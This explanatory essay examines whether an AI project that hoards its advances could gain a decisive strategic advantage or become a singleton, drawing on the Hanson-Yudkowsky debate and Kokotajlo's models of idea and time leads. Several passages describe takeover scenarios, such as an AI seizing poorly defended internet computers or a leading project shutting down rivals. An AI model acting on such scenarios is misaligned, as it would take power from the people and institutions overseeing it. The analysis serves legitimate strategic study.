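# Private AI advances and the conditions for one dominant agent

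## What does it mean for an AI project to keep its advances to itself?

An AI project is a company, state programme or team that develops artificial intelligence. Its advances are the new ideas, methods and models that make AI, or work that uses AI, more productive. A project can publish an advance, sell access to it, or keep it private and use it only in its own work. Economists and AI researchers disagree about where keeping advances private leads. A project that did so for long enough might get far enough ahead of every competitor to become the world's single dominant agent. Or several agents of comparable power might remain, which writers on the subject call a multipolar outcome.

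The economist Robin Hanson put the idea simply in November 2008, at the start of an online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how fast an AI might improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use it when improving the other, as a programmer might use a text editor to write a better compiler. Tools can also aid each other in a circle, and when the circle is short and the aid is strong, the whole set improves quickly for a while. Such bursts usually fade, and Hanson counts only three in human history that were large and long enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

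Hanson then imagines a company, UberTool, that brings a business plan to a venture capitalist. UberTool has chosen a set of tools that help improve one another and plans to spend millions on pushing them through such a burst. It may sell some minor patents along the way, but it keeps the main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own tool developers more productive, so that they can build better tools. It stays out of other industries until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most of them. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He is sceptical because he thinks effective tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

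Many companies guard trade secrets. UberTool is unusual because it delays nearly all its sales and instead uses its tools to develop the next ones faster. An AI project could follow the same plan with AI systems as the tools.

### Why an idea can be a private input

The plan depends on ideas being both nonrival and excludable, two terms from public finance that the economist Paul Romer uses in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a computer chip or an engineer's working day. A design is nonrival because any number of factories can follow it at once. A good is excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. Most rival goods are excludable, and some nonrival goods are too. Romer's example is the code of a computer program, which any number of machines could run but which encryption or a law against copying can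 reserve for its owner.

A better method for training AI models is a good of this kind. Every team and chip in the project can use it at the same time, at almost no extra cost. Other projects lack this input to production until the secret leaks or they make the same discovery.

Romer's worked example shows why such an input is worth more to a large producer. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers it makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (The paper prints trillions of megabytes, a slip in the units that leaves the ratios intact.) A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output, and the firm does not have to design the drive again. Had the firm spent 20,000 hours on the design, it could have had a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, and two factories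 would then turn out 6 million megabytes. Twice the inputs, design hours included, give three times the output. If A stands for the nonrival inputs, X for the rival ones and λ for any number above 1, then

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X), but F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

A firm that sells its drives at the cost of making one more will cover its factory and wages but earn nothing for the design, so anyone who invests in designs needs a way to profit from them. The firms in Romer's model sell their products for more than they cost to produce, while UberTool profits by using its designs in its own work.

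### Publishing, selling and internal use

An AI company can sell a secret product to everybody or use it only in-house. People often sort AI companies into open and closed, which counts both kinds as closed.

A developer that publishes its advances gives away the know-how behind them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), describes full openness as the prompt release of all relevant source code, together with free publication of algorithms and insights. A developer can also be partly open by releasing a model's weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines as the numerical parameters that capture what the model has learned. Others can then reuse, modify or adapt the model, though they may still not know how the developer trained it. Publishing can also benefit the developer. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that finds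 a way to exploit ore it could not reach before. The company profits even if every competitor copies the technique, because it owns the ore. Copying also takes time, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish.

A project that sells access to its model shares the benefits of its advances even if it keeps its methods private. Customers usually reach the model through an API, a connection over which their software sends requests and receives answers, while the weights and training methods stay on the seller's computers. But if the model is good at programming, programmers at rival projects can buy access and work faster too. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that rivals can also train their own models on the outputs they buy. Even an announcement can reveal a method. When OpenAI presented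 its o1 model, it showed a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, and Forethought judges that this alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, before or without release. The project withholds both the method and the service, as UberTool does. It gives up the revenue so that only its own people and machines become more productive.

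One company can do all of these at once. It might publish some old methods, sell a current model and reserve the newest for its own researchers. The advances it keeps to itself are then the difference between what its researchers can use and what an outsider can buy or copy. That difference may be large or almost nothing.

### Complements and growth

Productivity is output per unit of input, such as an hour of work. A team that used to finish 100 experiments a week and now finishes 120, with the same hours and equipment, has raised its productivity by 20 percent. A team that reaches 120 by hiring more people may not have raised it. Small growth rates compound over long periods. Romer reports that an hour of work in the United States produced ten times as much value in 1990 as a century earlier, which comes to about 2.3 percent growth a year.

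How much an advance adds depends on what the project can use with it. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, call activities complements if doing more of one increases the returns to doing more of another. In Romer's disk drive example, the better design and the second factory are complements. The better design adds 1 million megabytes a year with one factory (3 million instead of 2 million) and 2 million with two factories (6 million instead of 4 million). The relation is symmetric, so the second factory is also worth more to the firm with the better design. Together, the two improvements add 4 million megabytes a year, while the design alone would add 1 million and the factory alone 2 million.

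For an AI project, the complements are chips, electricity, data, laboratories, factories and skilled labour. A private advance is worth most to a project that already has plenty of them. The need for complements can also make copying less useful. Milgrom and Roberts used the concept to explain why firms outside Japan often gained little from adopting single elements of Japanese management. In their account, the firms lacked the other elements that made each one effective. A rival that steals one training method may also gain little from it.

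Much of the argument about dominance depends on whether growth is exponential or superexponential. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so at 10 percent a year, 100 becomes 110, then 121, then 133. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises. If it is 10 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third, 100 becomes 110, then 132, then 172.

Suppose one project has resources of 200 and another has 100. If both grow by 10 percent a year, the larger stays twice the size of the smaller. If instead each project's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, starting at 20 percent for the larger and 10 percent for the smaller, they reach 240 and 110 after one year. In the second year they grow by 24 and 11 percent, to about 298 and 122. The ratio is then 2.4 to 1, and it keeps rising. Forethought applies this reasoning to countries. Once AI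 can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn output into more labour, which yields more output, and growth may speed up. Forethought adds that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration.

The widening ratio comes from the assumption that each project's growth depends on its own size. If projects trade with and copy from one another, an advance in one speeds up the rest, and all may grow superexponentially with no change in their relative positions. Locality is the degree to which the growth from an advance stays inside the project that made it.

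### Monopoly, decisive strategic advantage and singleton

A company can dominate a market without dominating anything else. The US Department of Justice cites the Supreme Court's definition of monopoly power, "the power to control prices or exclude competition", and notes that such power must also last. According to the department, the firms that American courts have found to hold monopoly power had at least fifty percent of their market, and typically much more. A company with ninety percent of the market for AI programming tools might well qualify, but it would still have to pay taxes, obey courts and buy its electricity from others.

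Decisive strategic advantage is a much stronger condition. Bostrom defined it in 2014 as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough to enable an actor to achieve "complete world domination". An actor with this advantage may still be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or may try and fail, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo remarks in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945 is a disputed example. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

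*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton may reflect the wishes of many people or very few, and it need not be a tyranny. A democratic world republic would count, as would a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone.

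None of these conditions guarantees the next. A monopoly gives a firm power over prices in one market, but not over governments or armies. In Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would have a modest fraction of world output. He also thought that others would sooner confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than let it steal theirs. A decisive strategic advantage produces a singleton only if its holder acts on it and succeeds. A singleton can also form without a leading firm or country, for example if states agreed to form a world government after a catastrophe. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

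### From private advances to a dominant agent

For UberTool's business plan to lead to a single dominant agent, five conditions must hold: the project keeps its advances private, the advances speed up its own growth, it gains from them faster than they leak to others, it can obtain the complements it needs, and nobody stops it.

An AI project's advances can be more or less private, and they become less private over time. Employees change jobs, spies and hackers steal files, customers study products, and competitors discover the same ideas independently. Economists call this spread diffusion, or leakage.

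An advance can also stay secret but do little for growth. A project that uses AI to find one profitable drug gets richer once. To get the circle of mutual aid that UberTool relied on, it needs advances that make later advances arrive sooner, such as a method that lets its researchers run twice as many useful experiments.

Whether a project's lead grows depends partly on how many of its advances leak to followers. Suppose the leader, the project with the most usable advances, makes 20 new ones a year, while a follower makes 10 and picks up 5 of the leader's. The gap widens by 5 a year. If the follower picks up 15 instead, the gap shrinks by 5 a year. The leader's idea lead is the number of usable advances it has beyond the follower's, so a leader with 100 against a follower's 60 has an idea lead of 40. Its clock-time lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position,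 which is two years if the follower gains 20 advances a year and one year if it gains 40. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that projects could hoard ideas and build up a decisive lead. The later review corrected this argument for confusing idea lead with clock-time lead.

The complements to an AI project's advances mostly belong to other people. Hanson lists interdependence among the factors that affect how far the winner of a contest between firms gets ahead. When firms need inputs from each other, part of the winner's gain goes to its suppliers, and the size of that part depends on bargaining. Forethought considers German factories that build robots on the instructions of American AI. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gain, but if several AI companies compete for the work, the factory owners might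 capture most of it.

Hanson's list also includes antitrust action, which could stop the leader. Rivals or governments could go further, with trade restrictions, seizure of assets or war. Economic models often leave out the possibility that someone stops the leader. Forethought, for example, explicitly sets aside military intervention by other countries.

If each link had a four-in-five chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three, but the links are not independent. A project that refuses to sell its advances forgoes revenue that could pay for chips, and Kokotajlo's review lists the danger that competitors who do sell will overtake it. Selling would pay for the chips, but it would also share the gain with customers and give rivals a product to study.

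## Why has no inventor overtaken everyone else by keeping its tools secret?

Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed a real team with a plan like that of Hanson's imaginary UberTool. In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart published *Augmenting Human Intellect*, which proposed computer tools that would help their makers build better ones. He then led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years. In 1968, before about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, he demonstrated the team's hypertext, email, video conferencing and the first computer mouse to appear in public.

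Engelbart's team did not displace anyone. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his people dispersed. Hanson notes that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. He doubts that a look at modern software would have made much difference to Engelbart. Hanson thinks the team had the key insights but lacked the thousands of small ones that a large community supplies. A team that keeps its tools secret loses that community's help.

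Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's circle of improvement was too weak. A mouse lets a programmer work a little faster but leaves the programmer's brain as it was, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve the designer too. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) extends the point to all of history. People have gained from farming, science and computers but have never been able to use those gains to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could do the equivalent by buying more hardware or rewriting its own algorithms.

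Engelbart showed his tools to the public and never suggested that his team might take over the world, so his story tests only half of the UberTool plan. It is decent evidence that having good tools doesn't necessarily lead a team to runaway progress, but weak evidence about what secrecy would have added.

### Architecture and content

Early in his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky would put the chance above 10 percent. By the end of the debate, he attributed most of the difference to a disagreement over how AI systems improve.

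Hanson divides a system into architecture and content. The architecture is its most important and least modular features, which nobody can change without disturbing everything else. The content is the small modular features that developers can add one at a time. In a chess program, the method of searching through possible moves is architecture, and a stored opening is content.

He then describes an AI industry in which content matters most. A large community of developers has real customers, follows common architectural standards and shares much of its content. The systems improve mainly by accumulating content, and the more they have, the faster they accumulate it. Such an industry might grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead of the rest, since they all draw on the same stock. If the shared stock doubles in a year and one project secretly adds another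 2 percent, that project ends the year only 2 percent ahead of its rivals.

Hanson's favourite comparison is between minds and cities. By one estimate he cites, the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because people expect to gain from dealing with the other people there. Cities work well because their inhabitants have got many details right, so nobody worries that a genius will discover a deep theory of cities, build the perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world. Hanson expects that minds also work well because they get many details right.

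To pull away, one project would need a run of powerful architectural insights. Hanson supposes that there are twenty, each of which doubles the system's effectiveness and gives the project just enough of a boost to find the next. Together they would multiply effectiveness by 2²⁰, or about a million, which he still considers "nowhere near enough".

Hanson does not show how he reached that conclusion, but a rough calculation gives the scale. After a millionfold improvement, a project whose work is worth $10 million a year would do work worth $10 trillion a year, compared with about $64 trillion for the whole world economy in 2008. The result depends heavily on where the project starts. One that began with 1 percent of the world's capacity for AI research would need only seven doublings to exceed the other 99 percent, provided that nobody else improved. Hanson's arithmetic is therefore a much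 stronger argument against a small unknown team overtaking everyone else than against a large company doing so.

Hanson thought such insights were rare partly because of his experience in nine years as a computer researcher. Older AI researchers had told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He also relied on the career of Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, a program that Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, and he moved on to Cyc, whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson admired Cyc, but Yudkowsky thought it held almost no real knowledge and said he feared it no more than a dictionary program with lots of words in it.

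Hanson was still making the case eleven years later, in AI Impacts' September 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He calls progress "lumpy" if it arrives in a few large pieces. He says most innovation consists of many small steps with an occasional larger one, as the best locomotives available each year since about 1800 show. His most concrete measure is how often a paper is cited. A few papers have very many citations, but they account for a fairly small fraction of the total, and the pattern looks the same in every field.

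However, citations are a poor guide to private advances. They measure how widely other researchers use an idea, so they miss ideas that are kept secret. They also do not show how much an idea would have been worth to a project that had it alone. Hanson told AI Impacts that his mind would be changed by examples of single innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance, or by evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

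### One project against the rest of the world

Hanson used this argument to challenge Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014. Bostrom describes a project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources and surpasses the combined intellectual ability of humanity, perhaps within days or months. Hanson asked what could make one small project better at innovating than everyone else combined, when the rest of the world is also trying to innovate.

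Feedback alone does not give one project an advantage over the others. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, everyone who has it benefits. Suppose a project does 1 percent of the world's AI research and a new tool makes researchers 50 percent more productive. The project's share stays at 1 percent if everyone gets the tool, but rises to about 1.5 percent if only the project does.

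An isolated project also loses the sales revenue that usually pays for a firm's next improvement. Hanson added that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks, so a project would have to improve thousands of separate pieces of software to raise it. He compared Bostrom's readers to people in the year 1000 who hear that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. They might picture it as an object that one blacksmith could forge.

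*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints a later version of the argument. In it, Hanson says the small team must become more effective at some combination of innovating and stealing than the rest of the world combined. That requires one team to find a very powerful set of architectural innovations first and keep them secret for long enough. Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt this, including that architecture made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that humans outcompeted other primates mainly by sharing culture. He states the reasons very briefly. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites do not support his claims nearly as strongly as his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

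The challenge is hardest for the project Hanson had in mind, which starts tiny and has only weeks or months. It is easier for a project that can use everyone else's published work while publishing nothing, because it doesn't have to out-innovate the rest of the world to stay ahead.

### What makes winners unequal

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed a list of things that can hold back a winning firm, including interdependence and antitrust action. Hanson wrote the list by imagining several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added some of his own. Several of them bear directly on private advances.

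Cumulative advantage is the degree to which earlier wins help a firm win again. An advance that speeds up a project's own research has this effect by design. Yudkowsky focused mostly on this factor and one he called recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work or changes its own structure. A lawnmower maker has to sell its mowers before it can spend the proceeds on research, whereas an AI that writes a better version of itself can put the new version to work the same day. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

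A design is lumpy if its quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose a project makes 100 separate choices, each worth one point, and gets each one right half the time. Nearly all projects will score between 40 and 60. If one choice is worth all 100 points, half the projects will score 100 and half will score zero. In the second case, a firm that makes the right choice and keeps it secret has a large lead.

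Competitors gain more from an information leak when they share standards, because a firm can make better use of a rival's component if it fits the firm's own machine. Yudkowsky's "structure variance" is the opposite condition, in which competitors have built their systems on different designs. Their results then vary more, and they may find it harder to borrow from one another. Laws that stop firms from sharing standards or information can have a similar effect.

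Interdependence also makes it harder for one leader to pull far ahead, because part of the winner's gains goes to its suppliers. Yudkowsky suggested a contrasting case, in which an AI takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. Unlike a design, which many can use at once, a computer controlled by one AI is not available to others.

Yudkowsky also expected competitors to share more information if they have the same values or expect moderate rewards for moderate success, and less if each hopes to win a huge prize by being first. He thought this made Engelbart more willing to share the mouse with fellow scientists than rival AI projects would be to cooperate with each other.

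Hanson argued that large innovations have leaked more to others over time. The form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. Farming and industry produced far less inequality between winners and losers, which he attributed mainly to leakier information and partly to shared standards. In 2013 he added that the rise of humans, farming and industry all seem to have come mainly from better ways to share innovations. If he is right, a project that keeps its advances secret gives up what sped up growth before. But three events are a small sample, and Hanson himself called them a weak guide.

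### When knowledge stays inside

Yudkowsky accepted that leaks keep competitors close together but argued that AI projects would leak much less. In his debate with Hanson, he pointed out that an AI developer in 2008 could buy data but not ready-made concepts for a new system. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time will each form their own concept of it, and even if they run the same source code, their thoughts about the apple are in effect written in different languages. Sharing concepts is far harder if their architectures also differ. An AI could therefore modify its own code much more easily than it could sell the modification to an AI with a different design, so the compounding gains from its improvements would probably stay with that AI.

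Hanson answered that academic visionaries always pursue incompatible approaches, while makers of commercial software try much harder to match standards and share sources. He thought loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can pool their improvements.

Knowledge makes it easier to produce more knowledge, yet no country has used its lead in knowledge to move further and further ahead of the others. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky answered this objection from economics by arguing that improvements made in one country soon spread to others. China was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia by about 3 percent, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. By contrast, the ancestors of humans moved steadily away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Yudkowsky thought a system whose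 improvements did not spread could likewise move steadily ahead of others.

A rough historical test supports Yudkowsky's claim that large gaps can open when knowledge is not shared. The Americas exchanged almost no knowledge with Europe before 1492, and when the two met, the Europeans had ocean-going ships, steel and guns that nobody in the Americas could match. Much of sub-Saharan Africa, which also had little exchange with Europe, had fallen behind too. China developed fairly separately from Europe until recent times and was ahead in some periods and behind in others.

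Europe's advantage over the Americas is less encouraging for an AI project that plans to isolate itself. Europe belonged to a network of exchange across Asia and North Africa, and it got paper and gunpowder from China. The peoples of the Americas had a smaller network. The larger community of innovators came out ahead, as Hanson would expect, although crops, livestock and disease also differed between the continents. A secretive AI project would be in Europe's position only if it kept receiving knowledge from everyone else while sharing little of its own.

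Yudkowsky also described conditions that would make a takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in AI ability, extremely local. There would be few leading projects, with very different designs, and they would publish little. One of them would find a basic algorithmic improvement that no other project had. Its AI could spread over more and more hardware while still acting as a single system with coherent goals, and its abilities would rise sharply near the end of the process. A competitor that had been only seven days behind might then face a very large technological gap, and the leader could use those days to shut it down or restrict its growth.

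In the extreme case where progress is global, many projects have similar designs. Each gets most of its improvements from the others or from published research, and those that fall behind catch up easily. By the time one project has solved 90 percent of an important scientific problem, another has solved at least 88 percent of it.

Yudkowsky leaned towards the local outcome mainly because he expected very large returns when an AI reinvests in its own intelligence. To show how such returns could outweigh everything else, he described a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, though he called the example implausible. A rival would be unlikely to find the same trick within those five seconds, however open the field had been. But he came to regard the global outcome as "not completely unthinkable", partly because of Hanson's argument about standards and partly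 because chess programs had improved faster once their developers began to publish source code.

A global outcome, in which many AIs stay roughly equal, would not necessarily be good for people. Towards the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not zoom ahead of one another than that AIs as a group will not zoom ahead of humans. Human brains cannot install a better algorithm, so people could fall far behind all the AIs.

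### What later AI development bore out

Hanson's view of hardware held up better than Yudkowsky's. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most AI successes come when computers get cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. A year later AlexNet, a program that recognises images, set off the modern boom in AI. It was a neural network, a type of program that learns by adjusting the connections between simple units. The basic idea was decades old, and AlexNet made it work on a new scale by running on graphics processors. From then until 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. In the exchange he published with Hanson, Yudkowsky recalls a man asking whether he used neural networks in his work on AI, and replying, "I think emphatically not." He had expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer of 2008 could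 run a mind about as capable as a human one. Such an algorithm may still exist, but AI did not advance by finding it.

Hanson was partly right about content. He told Yudkowsky that AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humanity has learned, and today's language models do so by training on an enormous amount of human writing. But he had hoped for this from something like Cyc, and he called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, which is very largely how language models are built. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, which contributed little to language models.

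Yudkowsky also claimed support from AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that in 2017 taught itself to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress without much content. His reply has some merit, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games against itself, which is harder to arrange in business or biology. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II began by imitating human players.

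The history of neural network architecture doesn't fully fit either man's view. In 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, a design that developers soon applied to text, images, speech and much else. The field converged on it, as Hanson had predicted in saying that commercial developers would settle on standards. But the Transformer is also a fairly compact idea that improved a wide range of systems, and Hanson had thought such ideas very rare. It gave nobody a runaway lead because Google published it. Had Google kept it secret, other researchers might have taken months or years to find something similar. The case therefore supports Hanson's conclusion better than his reasoning, because sharing did more to prevent a runaway lead than the small size of the steps.

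People still dispute whether AIs can trade what they have learned. Developers can join a language model to one that handles images, and can sometimes combine two models by averaging their internal numbers. Averaging generally works only if both models were trained from the same starting point, so it is of little use between rival companies that each train their own. Yudkowsky expected projects to share data and let each AI redo the learning for itself, which is mostly what they do. He thought this would help keep growth local, but it has spread knowledge effectively. A rival with the same published methods, similar data and enough chips can train a similar model without seeing inside the leader's.

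Hanson's forecast of timing has held up worst. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several, and AI has since come much further than that estimate implied. But he was wrong about speed, and a whole industry can move fast without any one project getting far ahead. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote a book on AI, predicted this pattern in a comment on the extract that Muehlhauser posted. He expected that AI would begin to work, people would notice, and money and talent would then pour into the whole field, as they had into aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in France. Several companies now make the strongest models.

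Yudkowsky and Hanson both misjudged the size of the team. Yudkowsky thought a small project with a modest computer might be enough. Hanson wrote in 2014 that even projects as large as those behind nuclear weapons and rockets could not produce all the innovations a broadly capable system needs. Single companies have since built systems that can handle a very wide range of mental tasks, though they relied on the world's writing, other people's research and chips from outside suppliers. These companies have thousands of employees and spend billions of dollars, so they would need far fewer private doublings to outgrow everyone else than the small team Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about.

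## Does a project that hoards its ideas pull further ahead?

Hanson asked what could let one small project innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a project could pull ahead without innovating that fast. In his model, projects choose whether to publish each innovation or keep it private, and each project can use its own innovations and any that others publish. The project with the most private innovations therefore has the most innovations to use, however small its share of the world's total.

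Suppose a leader finds 20 ideas a year and a follower finds 15, and neither publishes any, while everyone else finds 500 and publishes them all. The leader then gains 520 usable ideas a year, the follower 515, and the rest of the world 500. The gap between leader and follower widens by 5 ideas a year, even though the leader makes less than 4 percent of the world's discoveries. Kokotajlo left the possibility that ideas help a project find more ideas out of this basic model, and he thought adding it would make the gap grow very quickly.

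An extra 5 ideas a year may not help a project much if it already has thousands. To show that a growing hoard could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, Kokotajlo also had to argue that a lead of realistic size could be enough.

### How long a lead would be enough?

Kokotajlo began with war, and proposed giving countries Elo ratings like those used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least a 400-point advantage over the entire world of thirty years earlier. His examples include the Germany of 1939 against the world of 1910, and the best fleets of 1850, which iron-hulled steamships had made obsolete by 1860. He said he was no historian but felt fairly confident.

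The Gulf War of 1991 is a more recent case. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the Situational Awareness series on AI and national security, uses it to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more.

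These examples show that a technological lead of a few decades can decide a battle or a short war, but ruling the world is much harder. The United States had at least as large an advantage in Afghanistan, and after twenty years it left the Taliban in power. If the German army of 1939 had fought in 1910, it might soon have run out of fuel, because the world produced far less of it then. The examples also concern large countries. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo reports that Paul Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a company could.

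Christiano expected the transition to advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution but to go 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo took this as his premise and divided the thirty-year lead by the speed-up. A lead of about four months to three years would then be enough. He considered technological leads of that length fairly common.

The leader would still have to keep its lead for a few years. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times as frequent, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. He also did not think a project would have to sell its advances to survive. DeepMind was then costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year, and he thought a leading project could live on money from investors, a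 parent company or a government for about five years.

Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the transition, hoarding their innovations while still using public research. The strongest company is a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. He wrote that six months would by then equal 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At his own speed-up of 10 to 100 times, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, so his figure holds only if the pace has risen to 30 to 300 times by then. The difference matters because 5 years is well short of the 30 he started from.

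Kokotajlo thought there was more than a 30 percent chance that some project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a transition. England tried to hoard its early industrial technology, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise. He did not see this as strong evidence against his view, because an entire economy can leak from many more places than one AI project can, and England had to keep its secrets for decades.

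### More ideas ahead, but less time

A few months later Kokotajlo found a mistake in the argument. He had treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time.

If every project hoards everything, and each finds new ideas in proportion to those it has, a project's stock of ideas K grows according to

K′ = gK,

where K′ is the number of new ideas a year and g is the growth rate. A follower that starts with K₂ ideas has K₂e^(gt) after t years. It reaches the leader's present stock, K₁, after

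ln(K₁/K₂)/g years.

If the leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and the growth rate g is 0.5 a year, the follower is 1.4 years behind. Two years later the stocks are about 544 and 272. The leader's advantage has grown from 100 ideas to 272, but the follower still needs 1.4 years to reach the leader's current stock. Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. If one car enters the ramp three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches the highway three seconds after the first.

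If a project's progress depends only on its own stock of ideas, its lead in time stays fixed, because the follower goes through the same stages later. If every project finds 100 ideas a year regardless of its stock, a leader that is one year ahead stays one year and 100 ideas ahead, and those 100 ideas become a smaller and smaller share of the total. If growth speeds up with size, the leader pulls further ahead even in relative terms. Take again a leader with 200 ideas and a follower with 100, whose growth rates start at 20 and 10 percent a year and rise in proportion to their stocks. With continuous growth, the follower reaches 200 after five years, and by then the leader's stock has grown without limit. Real growth always has limits, but the gap in ideas can widen rapidly while the lead stays at five years.

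Real projects also use ideas that other people publish. Kokotajlo considers a leader that finds 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets 90 percent from public research, which helps the project behind it equally. The gap in ideas still widens a little, but the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

In a numerical version of Kokotajlo's example, a leader has 100 private ideas and a follower has 10. If the follower gains 30 ideas a year, the leader is 3 years ahead. Later the leader is 120 ideas ahead, but the whole field has sped up and the follower gains 300 a year, so the lead has shrunk to 0.4 years, or about five months. To stay 3 years ahead, the leader would have needed 900 more private ideas than the follower. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a 3-year lead throughout the transition would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century, at least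 for a project that makes only a small part of the world's progress.

The lead a project gains by hoarding depends on what share of its new ideas it finds itself and how fast the stock of ideas grows. A rough calculation assumes that public and private discoveries grow at the same steady rate and that the follower has only the public ones. If the leader finds 10 percent of its new ideas itself, it ends up with 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as many usable ideas as the follower. When the stock doubles every year, that is a lead of about eight weeks. At 30 percent, the leader has 1.43 times as many ideas and is about six months ahead. If the stock doubles every month instead, the same 1.43 ratio is a lead of only about two weeks.

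Kokotajlo thought that a company making 30 percent of the strategically relevant progress at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The calculation only weakly supports this. Having 43 percent more ideas would probably help a company win customers, but it would hardly let the company overpower the world unless a few of those ideas were worth far more than the rest, or its share of progress kept rising.

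Its share might well rise. Kokotajlo's review lists several things that could lengthen a lead. A project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, more users may give it more data, and big companies often lobby for regulations that slow their competitors. But he now thought these effects would have to be very strong to overcome the automatic loss of time. He recommended leaving his original post out of a collection of the best writing of 2019. When a reader replied that a decisive advantage was still possible, Kokotajlo agreed but said his argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, that such an advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread among projects.

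### Does power come from ideas or from time?

Another reader asked whether the ability to gain a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his own model a bit janky. It assumed that power came from a lead in time, but also that the lead needed shrank as progress sped up. He thought data on whether the two had changed in step would be a good test, but he had none.

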